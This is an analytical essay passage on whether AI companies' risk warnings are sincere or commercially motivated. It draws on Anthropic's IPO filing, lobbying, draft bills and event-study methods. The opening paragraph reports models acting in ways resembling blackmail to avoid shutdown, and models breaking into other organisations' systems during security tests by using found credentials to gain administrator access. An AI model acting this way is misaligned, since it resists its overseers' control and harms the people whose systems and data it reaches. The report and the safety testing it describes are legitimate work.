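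Mills highlights a related warning that autonomous AI could produce work faster than human reviewers can check it. Anthropic also acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, sometimes to avoid being shut down. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to escape oversight.

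Hope and colleagues would expect investors to notice disclosures as specific as these. Outsiders can check some of them, because other organisations own the systems the models broke into. But the disclosures are better evidence of whether AI is dangerous than of why Anthropic warns about it. The company had already disclosed the break-ins, and presenting them as hypothetical after the Alphabet case would have been reckless.

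Anthropic also warned investors that its own public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation," as Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. This complicates the theory that companies warn to protect themselves in court. A warning may help a company defend itself against shareholders, but people injured by its product can quote the warning to show that the company foresaw the harm.

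Anthropic's positions on safety had already led to a dispute with the US government. The company had refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a national security risk. A district court found in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

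A company has much less reason to exaggerate lost business to people it wants to buy its shares than it does in a lawsuit against the government, so this part of the filing is decent evidence that Anthropic's stance on military use cost it money. But the stance concerned surveillance and weapons, not extinction. Refusing a government's terms may show that Amodei will lose money over a principle without showing that he believes his forecasts.

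### Extraordinary or played down

Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of share sales and wrote that no company in modern times had gone to such "existential extremes." Two days later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and has long argued that it could kill everyone, reached nearly the opposite view. The first of ten conclusions in his *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is that the company mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice," and treats aligning AI with human intentions as a mostly prosaic problem. He thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

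Mills and Mowshowitz judge the filing by different standards. Mills compares Anthropic with other companies that have sold shares, and by that standard the filing is very strange. Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, but the filing's sentence about existential risk includes no probability. It also includes no date, unlike Amodei's September forecast about swarms of AI agents.

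Mowshowitz's comparison is the better test of the hype hypothesis because it keeps the speaker the same and changes the audience. It suggests that Anthropic speaks more softly to people who are about to buy its shares. This counts against the advertising version of the hypothesis, in which investors are the people the company most wants to frighten. It also counts slightly against the explanation that the warnings are sincere, which predicts similar terms for every audience. It fits well with the broader hype hypothesis, that companies soften their warnings when the warnings stop serving their commercial interests.

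Lawyers might have produced the same softening without any input from the marketing department. They prefer sentences that nobody can prove false, such as "concerns have been raised." A confident statement that the product may well kill everyone would be hard to defend if someone later showed that the board had never discussed it.

Mowshowitz's comparison also needs some care because Hubinger's post is a harsher standard than Amodei's essays, and Hubinger doesn't run the company. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether humanity had the maturity to use it. But he also rejected what he calls doomerism, including the belief that disaster is inevitable, and expressed a deep faith in humanity's ability to prevail.

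### What the sales passages sell

Comparing sections within the offering documents avoids most of this problem. Lawyers review the founders' letter and the business description as well as the risk factors, and the company can be sued over all three. But the risk factors are meant to warn buyers, while the other two sections are meant to attract them. If talk of AI's dangers helps sell shares, we would expect Anthropic to feature it prominently in the founders' letter and the business description.

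| Text | Danger | Benefits and business |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's January essay | "Almost unimaginable power" in the hands of systems that may lack the maturity for it | Brief; he had covered the benefits in an earlier essay |
| Opening of the prospectus | Implied by the condition "if managed well" | Faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases |
| Founders' letter | Anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good" | Anthropic's purpose is to realise the benefits and avoid the dangers |
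| Risk factors | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," uncontrolled models, weapons | Harm to Anthropic's reputation, finances and operations |
| Roadshow video | One of 11 chapters, on "Frontier and safety research" | Products, three named customers, computing power and finances |

In the opening, Anthropic told investors that AI would transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet did. The company barely mentioned danger there. It could state its product's power directly and report its revenue, so it didn't need to imply that power by calling the product deadly.

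The roadshow began on November 10, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it was offering about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. The most prominent quotation on the offering's website is the passage about science, growth and cures, and the video follows it. The video's chapter on frontier and safety research could describe real hazards, but it could just as well reassure investors, and its title pairs safety with the research that makes models more powerful. The customers with their own chapters are the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, the consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG.

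At those numbers, each dollar that fear took off the price would have cost Anthropic about $801 million. The filing puts the benefits first, as one would expect from a company that thought talk of danger might lower the price, or at least doubted that it would raise it. This ordering is the clearest evidence in the filing on the advertising version, and it counts against that version.

The founders' letter is a partial exception. The founders wrote that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself," and they inferred the danger directly from that power. This is close to the reasoning behind the advertising version. But they then turned immediately to Anthropic's values, and they appealed to investors by presenting the company as one that takes the danger seriously.

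Ortutay similarly writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. She notes that the company courts business customers by emphasising its caution. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Amodei spoke at the Nasdaq on the first day of trading about the "gigantic difference" between a future in which people pay little attention to safety and one in which they are obsessed with it. He said this obsession had been part of Anthropic from the start.

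A company that markets itself as the careful supplier gains if people believe AI in general is risky, but loses if they believe its own models are. Customers who think AI is harmless have no reason to pay extra for a careful supplier. The risk factors contain many admissions about Anthropic's own models that a marketing department would have wanted to leave out.

The most organised attack on Anthropic during the share sale targeted its safety claims. On November 18, the day before trading began, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 extinction statement, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the coalition.

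The signers, who disagree about almost everything else, include Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. At least one signer, Igor Babuschkin, has a commercial interest of his own, since he co-founded xAI and runs an AI company. The statement is a brief accusation and contains no evidence about how investors responded to the branding. It does show that critics can believe every warning and still think the company profits from its reputation for giving them.

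Mowshowitz's reading of the business plan supports the coalition's complaint. He says the core of the plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also described this prospect in the risk factors, warning that AI might progress beyond its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. Investors who like the plan are paying for speed and capability, and neither passage suggests that they would pay more because the prospect is frightening.

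A private conversation reported in The Information is consistent with this. Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati write that at a meeting with investors and advisers earlier in 2026, one of Anthropic's directors suggested a charm offensive about AI's benefits in areas such as drug discovery. Amodei refused. "The stakes here are more existential," he said, according to someone who was there.

The director evidently thought a more cheerful tone would help the company, and Amodei rejected the advice in front of people with money at stake. This is some evidence that he wasn't choosing his tone to please them, though it rests on one person's memory. By November the company was promising cures for major diseases on its offering website, and its roadshow included a chapter on a drug maker, so it may have eventually taken the director's advice.

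The filing is much weaker evidence about the other two versions of the accusation. Anthropic warned that an accident at any frontier lab could bring "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business." According to the regulatory version, the company privately welcomes such rules. But a company with that plan would not reveal it in a document that David Sacks could read, so the filing would likely include the same warning whether or not that version is true.

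On the distraction version of the claim, the risk factors do cover many present harms, including cyberattacks, misinformation, and data centres' use of land, water and power. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, complains that these harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and nothing about workers losing skills because of it. He has compiled a register of AI harms with Oxfam and wants companies to publish a second document about the harms to everyone else. This is a fair criticism of prospectuses, but the omission would be there even if Anthropic had never mentioned extinction, because it follows from the SEC's rule.

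### Other companies' filings

SpaceX offers the closest comparison, because it owns xAI and sold shares in the same year. Its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, by Ortutay's count. SpaceX warned that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of Grok, xAI's chatbot, carried heightened risks, such as explicit images of people who hadn't consented, misinformation and action by regulators. These are present and rather embarrassing harms from a product already on sale.

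If Musk thought that talk of human extinction attracted investors, SpaceX's share sale was an excellent opportunity to use it. Yet when Anthropic filed four months later, Mills described its existential warnings as the first of their kind, which suggests that SpaceX had not given any. The comparison is imperfect because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so AI is only part of its risk.

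The older technology companies Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta did not mention extinction in the following warnings to investors about AI. In July 2023, two months after Kevin Scott signed the extinction statement, Microsoft warned in its annual report that its algorithms might be flawed, that its data might be biased and that poor practices in developing AI could harm customers or society. Alphabet has warned since its 2018 annual report that AI could raise ethical and legal problems that damage its brands. Meta's report for 2023 listed misinformation, discrimination and copyright infringement among the possible consequences of its AI work.

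The wider survey by Saeri and colleagues found the same pattern, with far more of the listed AI developers acknowledging discrimination than misalignment. Microsoft's silence doesn't prove that its executives disbelieve what Scott signed, because a risk belongs in an annual report only if it is material to shareholders. Microsoft's lawyers may have thought that a warning about the end of the world wouldn't help investors decide whether to own Microsoft shares. But misalignment that falls short of catastrophe could also hurt shareholders, so leaving it out of the report is harder to excuse.

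Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta also risk less by leaving such warnings out of their filings. They earn most of their money from established businesses, and their chief executives haven't written long essays about catastrophe that a plaintiff could quote. Anthropic depends almost entirely on AI and has warned publicly about its risks for years. These two differences could explain most of the variation between the filings, even if the executives of all four companies believed the same things.

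OpenAI submitted its draft paperwork confidentially, so its risk disclosures can't yet be compared with Anthropic's. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats Anthropic's wording as a precedent. Because lawyers copy precedents, a sentence about existential risk in OpenAI's prospectus will be even weaker evidence than Anthropic's was. The founders' letter and the roadshow will deserve more attention, because no rule requires OpenAI to mention danger in either.

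## Testimony and lobbying compared with public warnings

Securities law requires companies to disclose their risks, but AI companies have asked for regulation without any law requiring them to. Sacks and others think they want rules that would cripple smaller competitors. A company's lobbying, its letters about particular bills and its leaders' political donations show which rules it works for after calling for regulation in public.

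### How a company can profit from a rule that binds it

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes this passage in discussing AI.

Suppose a large AI company has $1 billion in annual sales, and a small rival has $20 million in sales and $4 million in profit. A new rule requires safety audits that cost each company $5 million a year. The small company loses $1 million a year and closes. If half its customers move to the large company and bring in $6 million after the cost of serving them, the large company is $1 million better off after paying for its own audits.

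This works only if the cost is fixed and the small company has to pay it. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company survives and the large one just loses $5 million. A rule whose cost grows with sales, such as a mandatory delay before each release, also hurts the large company most.

Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win political support. Baptists campaigned to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought the sales were wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Bootleggers liked the ban because they made money when their legal competitors had to close one day a week.

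In the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation, one group supports a rule on moral grounds and another supports it because they profit from it. An AI company could include both groups, with safety researchers who are sincerely afraid of AI and shareholders who would profit from the rules those researchers support. The company's warnings could then serve its commercial interests without anyone lying.

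One test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports rules that bind itself or only rules that bind others. This test is weak when the company already does what a rule requires, because it pays nothing extra while its rivals have to catch up. (Philip Morris backed federal regulation of cigarettes that smaller tobacco companies opposed.) Support for a rule that would cost the company more than its rivals is much better evidence.

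### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

Altman told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, that if AI went wrong it could go "quite wrong," and he proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the licences. To many critics, this looked like a request for a barrier to entry. But he also asked senators to put the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and not to slow down startups or open-source developers. In 2015, he had already called for governments to regulate superhuman AI.

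In Europe, however, OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation. In a September 2022 paper sent to European Union officials, which *Time* magazine revealed the following June, it argued that the EU's AI Act shouldn't treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, so OpenAI was trying to avoid a rule that would have bound it. Altman could have changed his mind in the eight months between the paper and his testimony, but he threatened to leave Europe only eight days after testifying.

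On May 8, 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He had proposed a similar licensing system two years earlier. Two months before the hearing, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws.

Altman's reversal on licensing is hard to explain if OpenAI wanted regulation to exclude rivals. OpenAI had far more revenue and more rivals in 2025 than in 2023, so a licence should have become more attractive to it. The reversal is also hard to explain if Altman's policy positions follow from his fear of extinction, since he hadn't announced that the danger had shrunk. He may have lost faith in the government's competence, but a simpler explanation is that he told each committee something close to what it wanted to hear. In 2023, senators from both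 parties regretted never having regulated social media, while the 2025 hearing was called "Winning the AI Race."

### California's two safety bills

An executive risks nothing by testifying about a hypothetical agency, so a company's position on a bill close to passing is a harder test of its warnings. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold that would have exempted nearly every startup. Developers of covered models would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

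OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models instead and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. The first argument was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he asked for a federal agency, but Congress had no comparable law ready to pass. The regulatory version doesn't predict this opposition, at least if such laws protect large labs, as Sacks says. The opposition also gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's sincerity, because Altman had signed the extinction statement only the year before.

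Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the bill, in particular by removing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but he stopped short of endorsing it. Musk supported the bill, which would have covered his company xAI. Governor Newsom then vetoed it.

The following year's bill, SB 53, mainly required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, but OpenAI did not and asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European commitments instead.

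SB 53 would have required little change from Anthropic. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports Amodei saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already voluntarily published the kind of policies the bill covers. Anthropic's endorsement therefore doesn't show whether the company was sincere or wanted to impose its existing practices on rivals. Amodei's opposition to a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, described in the same article, is slightly better evidence of sincerity, since the ban would have freed Anthropic from rules it couldn't predict. New York and Illinois have since joined California in passing laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

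### Money for elections

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, helped launch Leading the Future in August 2025. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of campaigns that present regulation as undesirable. Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump.

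OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is helping to fund Leading the Future, a political group that tries to defeat politicians who write strict AI laws. He would be unlikely to do this if OpenAI's leaders had warned about extinction to get strict laws that protected the company. The group does want a single national law to replace the states' laws, but with light regulation. However, Brockman spent his own money and may not agree with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

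Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation fits sincere belief and the regulatory version equally well, because Anthropic would want stricter laws under either. It was also small for Anthropic, amounting to less than four hours' revenue at the rate the company was earning by May.

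### What experts and news reports say about the industry

Researchers have also tried to establish what the AI industry as a whole, beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, wants from governments. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 anonymous sessions of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone who was then working for a company developing general-purpose AI.

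Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews included any discussion of companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said AI developers weren't yet trying to build barriers to competition because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars.

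The first reason no longer holds because AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The second still holds for companies that train the most expensive models, but not for the many that train cheaper ones. The study is therefore evidence of what informed people feared in early 2024, but it can't establish what Anthropic wanted in late 2026.

Some of the interviews support suspicion of the companies. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to copy their existing practices, which would force competitors, but not them, to spend money. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, as OpenAI had been in Brussels. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials think about, as an important channel of influence. An AI ethics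 researcher complained that too much attention to generated text and images left police, military and surveillance uses unexamined. The distraction version makes a similar complaint, but about attention to extinction.

The paper also questions the sincerity of some accusers, since companies sometimes accuse others of regulatory capture when doing so serves their own interests. It cites Andreessen Horowitz as one example.

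Birhane and colleagues instead searched 100 news articles for 27 ways companies can capture regulation, which they grouped into five categories. Seventy-five were Reuters stories published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The researchers picked the other 25 at random from articles they had collected while studying capture. They found 249 instances in total, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

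The researchers also recorded the arguments that people in the articles made for what the companies wanted, and sorted them into 11 recurring types. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. None of the 11 types is a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest is an appeal to national interest, which includes warnings about losing the "AI race."

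This counts against the regulatory version, because the industry and its allies mostly argued in the news for fewer rules, by promising progress. The evidence is still consistent with the advertising version, since a company can tell investors that its product is terrifying and also tell legislators not to regulate it. It is also consistent with the distraction version, which predicts resistance to rules on present harms such as privacy and copyright violations, and the second most common category of mechanism involved breaking or stretching existing laws on such matters.

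The published counts are less reliable than they look. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, they had no mechanism in common. They settled on final labels by discussing their disagreements, so the counts depend heavily on those discussions. The choice of articles also affected the counts. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories.

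The list of mechanisms also includes playing down risks and posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action, so a company could qualify either by minimizing danger or by warning about it too much. The study also treats Apple, Nvidia and Meta as part of the same industry as Anthropic. Its totals would look much the same even if one lab had lobbied for strict laws while the rest lobbied against them.

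### What Anthropic's positions have cost it

The regulatory version of the commercial-interest argument fits Anthropic best, because Anthropic has asked for regulation more persistently than any other lab. It has also had the most trouble with the government.

The Pentagon had already threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk when the company refused to give way in their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic therefore knew the likely consequences, which makes its refusal a costly signal. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that when the formal designation came, Amodei apologised for a leaked memo to staff. He had written in it that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company supported AI regulation and had told the truth about job losses. He may have been wrong about the administration's motives, but a chief executive who keeps issuing warnings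 that he thinks have antagonised the government isn't behaving as the hype hypothesis predicts.

The dispute with the Commerce Department did more immediate damage. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its staff (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal charges in a letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the public model, and LawAI, a legal research group, called the result a de facto licensing regime. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

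Nobody outside Anthropic knows what those 18 days cost the company. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of its revenue, it lost about $230 million in revenue, not counting later sales lost from customers who switched permanently to a competitor.

It is less clear that Anthropic's warnings led to the export controls. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's response to concerns about weaknesses in Fable 5. If that is true, the controls resulted from a careless launch. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, wrote that the government had never explained the controls to Anthropic, and placed them after the Pentagon's designation in the sequence of events. Many people suspected that the answer to the headline of Combs (2026), *Is Trump using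 national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, was yes. Even if they were right, the punishment might have been for the quarrel over weapons. Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, discusses the order as unprecedented, so Anthropic could hardly have foreseen it. The harm it did to the company is therefore little evidence of what Anthropic was willing to risk when it gave its warnings.

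Sceptics also reply that a fight with an unpopular government is good for the brand. The American Bazaar (2026) discussed the quarrel over military use alongside Anthropic's May funding round, and investors clearly weren't scared off. But sales were growing so fast that the company might have raised as much or more without the quarrel.

Amodei gives the sceptics better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many employees joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in the same way. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and hopes it will push other companies to behave better. By his account, then, a reputation for caution benefits Anthropic. He also says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both claims can be true, and an outsider would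 need to know the size of each effect to judge whether caution has helped Anthropic commercially overall.

### The bill that Anthropic wrote

Anthropic's own legislative proposals offer the clearest recent comparison of what a company says and what it does. In June 2026, Amodei proposed aviation-style rules that would have let the government block or reverse the release of frontier models that failed high safety standards. The framework Anthropic published that month would have covered only companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic also said that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to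 block dangerous AI deployments*.

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises these terms and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the bill represented the June framework.

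Safety advocates disagreed. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) pointed out that under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale. It would also have let evaluators certify themselves, overridden state laws on frontier AI, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July, though he thought it better on company security and on the risks of automated AI research.

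Sacks attacked the same draft for reaching too far, writing that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The threshold is low on its own. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach it in about 7 million hours, which would cost roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded startup can afford that. But if a law also includes the June framework's test of revenue or research spending, a startup that spends $14 million on training would fall far below the limit. Whether Sacks is right therefore depends on that second condition, and if he were making the complaint honestly, he would ask Congress to keep it.

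The two attacks imply different motives. If Anthropic wanted to burden small rivals, it should have wanted demanding audits with a high fixed cost. Hashim quotes a lawyer who predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer cheap, undemanding audits. Such audits would do little to keep rivals out. The draft looks more like the capture that most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared, in which a company obtains weak rules for itself.

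Hashim's explanation is that Anthropic was protecting itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it. The company had lost two models to a Commerce Department order four months earlier, so even people who sincerely fear their technology might understandably demand judicial oversight. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* reports that, in talks over a Senate bill, Anthropic objected to giving the department an ongoing injunction power, which the same concern may explain. In those talks it also pushed for companies to disclose the risks of their systems publicly, which would bind Anthropic too. But a company that thinks AI might kill everyone would presumably accept some risk of an unfair order so that the government could act quickly, and the draft gave more weight to protecting the company.

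Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that some of Amodei's newer ideas weren't ready to become law. He admitted that the language on state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a bill sent to legislators shows them what a company would settle for. That seems right, and it makes the draft better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the company's essays.

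### Who would pay for a slowdown

Amodei's newer proposals would cost Anthropic more. His September essay called for outside evaluators inside the labs, for democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI, and for coordination with China alongside continued export controls. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of this had already become law in Europe in August 2025, and that Amodei didn't mention it. A new duty adds less expense for a company that already has to meet it in one of its largest markets.

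The November essay proposed five principles for legislation, and the burden of each falls differently.

| Provision | Who would bear the cost | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, testing and audits | Every developer above the threshold, mostly as a fixed cost | The largest labs, if the threshold catches small rivals |
| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | Labs with secrets to protect | Anthropic slightly, because it already works with them |
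| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps build the next | Labs that rely most on their own models for research | Rivals just behind them, if the wait doesn't yet bind those rivals |
| Pacing the frontier, with an antitrust waiver | Shareholders of every frontier lab, and customers waiting for better models | The leaders, if the rules preserve their order |
| Export controls on chips (from the September essay) | Chip makers and Chinese labs | American labs |

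Export controls are the clearest example of a rule that binds others, but the proposed wait would restrict Anthropic itself. Anthropic told investors that its plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, so a law that interrupted this process would disrupt a central part of its business. A company seeking only an advantage over small rivals would have no reason to propose such a law.

The effect of pacing on competition depends on how Congress designs it. If every lab had to wait equally long between models, newcomers would find it harder to overtake the leaders. If the law set a ceiling on capability that rose on a schedule, rivals could catch up while the leaders waited at the ceiling. A lab sincere about safety might accept either design, but one that wanted protection from competition would insist on the first. Amodei hasn't yet had to choose between the two designs in an actual bill.

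Employees have also asked for a slower pace. More than 1,000 people at frontier labs signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) answers the common objection that a slowdown would hurt American companies and let Chinese companies overtake them. It argues that slowing American labs would slow Chinese labs too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and less to steal. Signers who own shares in their employers would still bear part of the financial cost of a slowdown.

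Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles without a law requiring it. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. A company has good reason to do less alone than it would accept for everyone if its rivals aren't waiting, but also if it wants credit for restraint without giving up much.

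The delay in training is the larger sacrifice if Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to begin in November, but outsiders can't check that. They will be able to see what it lobbies for in 2027, when a new Congress takes up AI legislation, with Democrats controlling both houses, as Parekh notes. If Anthropic's next draft contains the wait of 60 to 90 days and gives someone the power to enforce it, that will be hard to explain under the regulatory version of the argument. Amodei's critics will have a much better case than they have now if the wait appears only in essays.

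## Whether warnings move share prices and investment

A company's lobbying shows which rules it wants, but not whether its warnings make money. Its share price would be better evidence of that. If the advertising version of the hype hypothesis is right, the price should rise soon after a warning.

### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with one company's news. Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of a piece of news from the movement of the whole market. They start with the share's usual relation to the market, which they estimate from perhaps 120 to 250 trading days before the news came out. This gives them two numbers. Beta is the percentage by which the share typically moves when the market moves 1 percent, and alpha is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move. They then calculate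 the part of the share's return that this relation doesn't predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Suppose a share has a beta of 1.2 and an alpha of zero. On the day its chief executive warns of a catastrophe, the market falls 1 percent and the share falls 0.5 percent. Given the market's fall, the share would be expected to lose 1.2 percent, so its abnormal return is −0.5 − (−1.2) = +0.7 percent. A newspaper might report that the share fell after the warning, even though it did better than expected given the market's fall.

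News can leak early, and investors can take days to digest it, so researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days. If the abnormal returns were +0.4 percent the day before the warning, +0.7 percent on the day and −0.2 percent the day after, the three-day total would be +0.9 percent. The researchers then compare this total with the standard deviation of the share's abnormal returns on days without news. If that is 2 percent for one day, it is 2 × √3, or about 3.46 percent, over three days. The total of 0.9 percent is about a quarter of that, so it could easily be chance. To count as significant by the usual standard, it would have to exceed 1.96 × 3.46 = 6.8 percent.

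The method detects only the effects of warnings that surprise investors. Amodei has warned about AI for years, so investors may already expect his next warning. If they do, the price shouldn't move when it comes, even if his reputation for giving warnings raised the company's value long ago. The most useful events are therefore unexpected warnings, such as an executive's first.

Researchers also need to list the warnings before they look at prices. If 40 warnings had no effect, about two would still pass a 5 percent significance test by chance, and a critic who searched for price rises after warnings would find them.

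### How small an effect would show

With daily noise of 2 percent, a one-day abnormal return is significant if it is larger than 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 percent in either direction. But a warning that truly raised the price by 3.9 percent would pass this test only half the time, because noise would push the measured return below the threshold as often as above it. For a researcher to detect the effect four times out of five, it has to be larger by a further 0.84 standard deviations:

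(1.96 + 0.84) × 2% = 5.6%

Averaging over independent events divides the noise by the square root of their number. With thirty events, the smallest effect a researcher could reliably detect is 5.6 percent ÷ √30, or about 1 percent.

A 1 percent change in share price is a lot of money for a company as large as Anthropic, which was worth about $1.5 trillion at its initial public offering price. Each warning could have added $10 billion to the company's value, and a study of thirty warnings would probably have missed it. A study that finds no effect can therefore rule out a large percentage change, but not a smaller one that would still matter to the company.

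Thirty independent warnings are also hard to find. Warnings tend to come in bursts, as they did after Coxon's resignation, and investors respond to each burst roughly as a whole. If thirty warnings came in ten bursts of three, the smallest detectable effect would be about 1.8 percent. For the same reason, a dozen AI shares that all fall on one day are much closer to one observation than to twelve.

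### Labs without a share price

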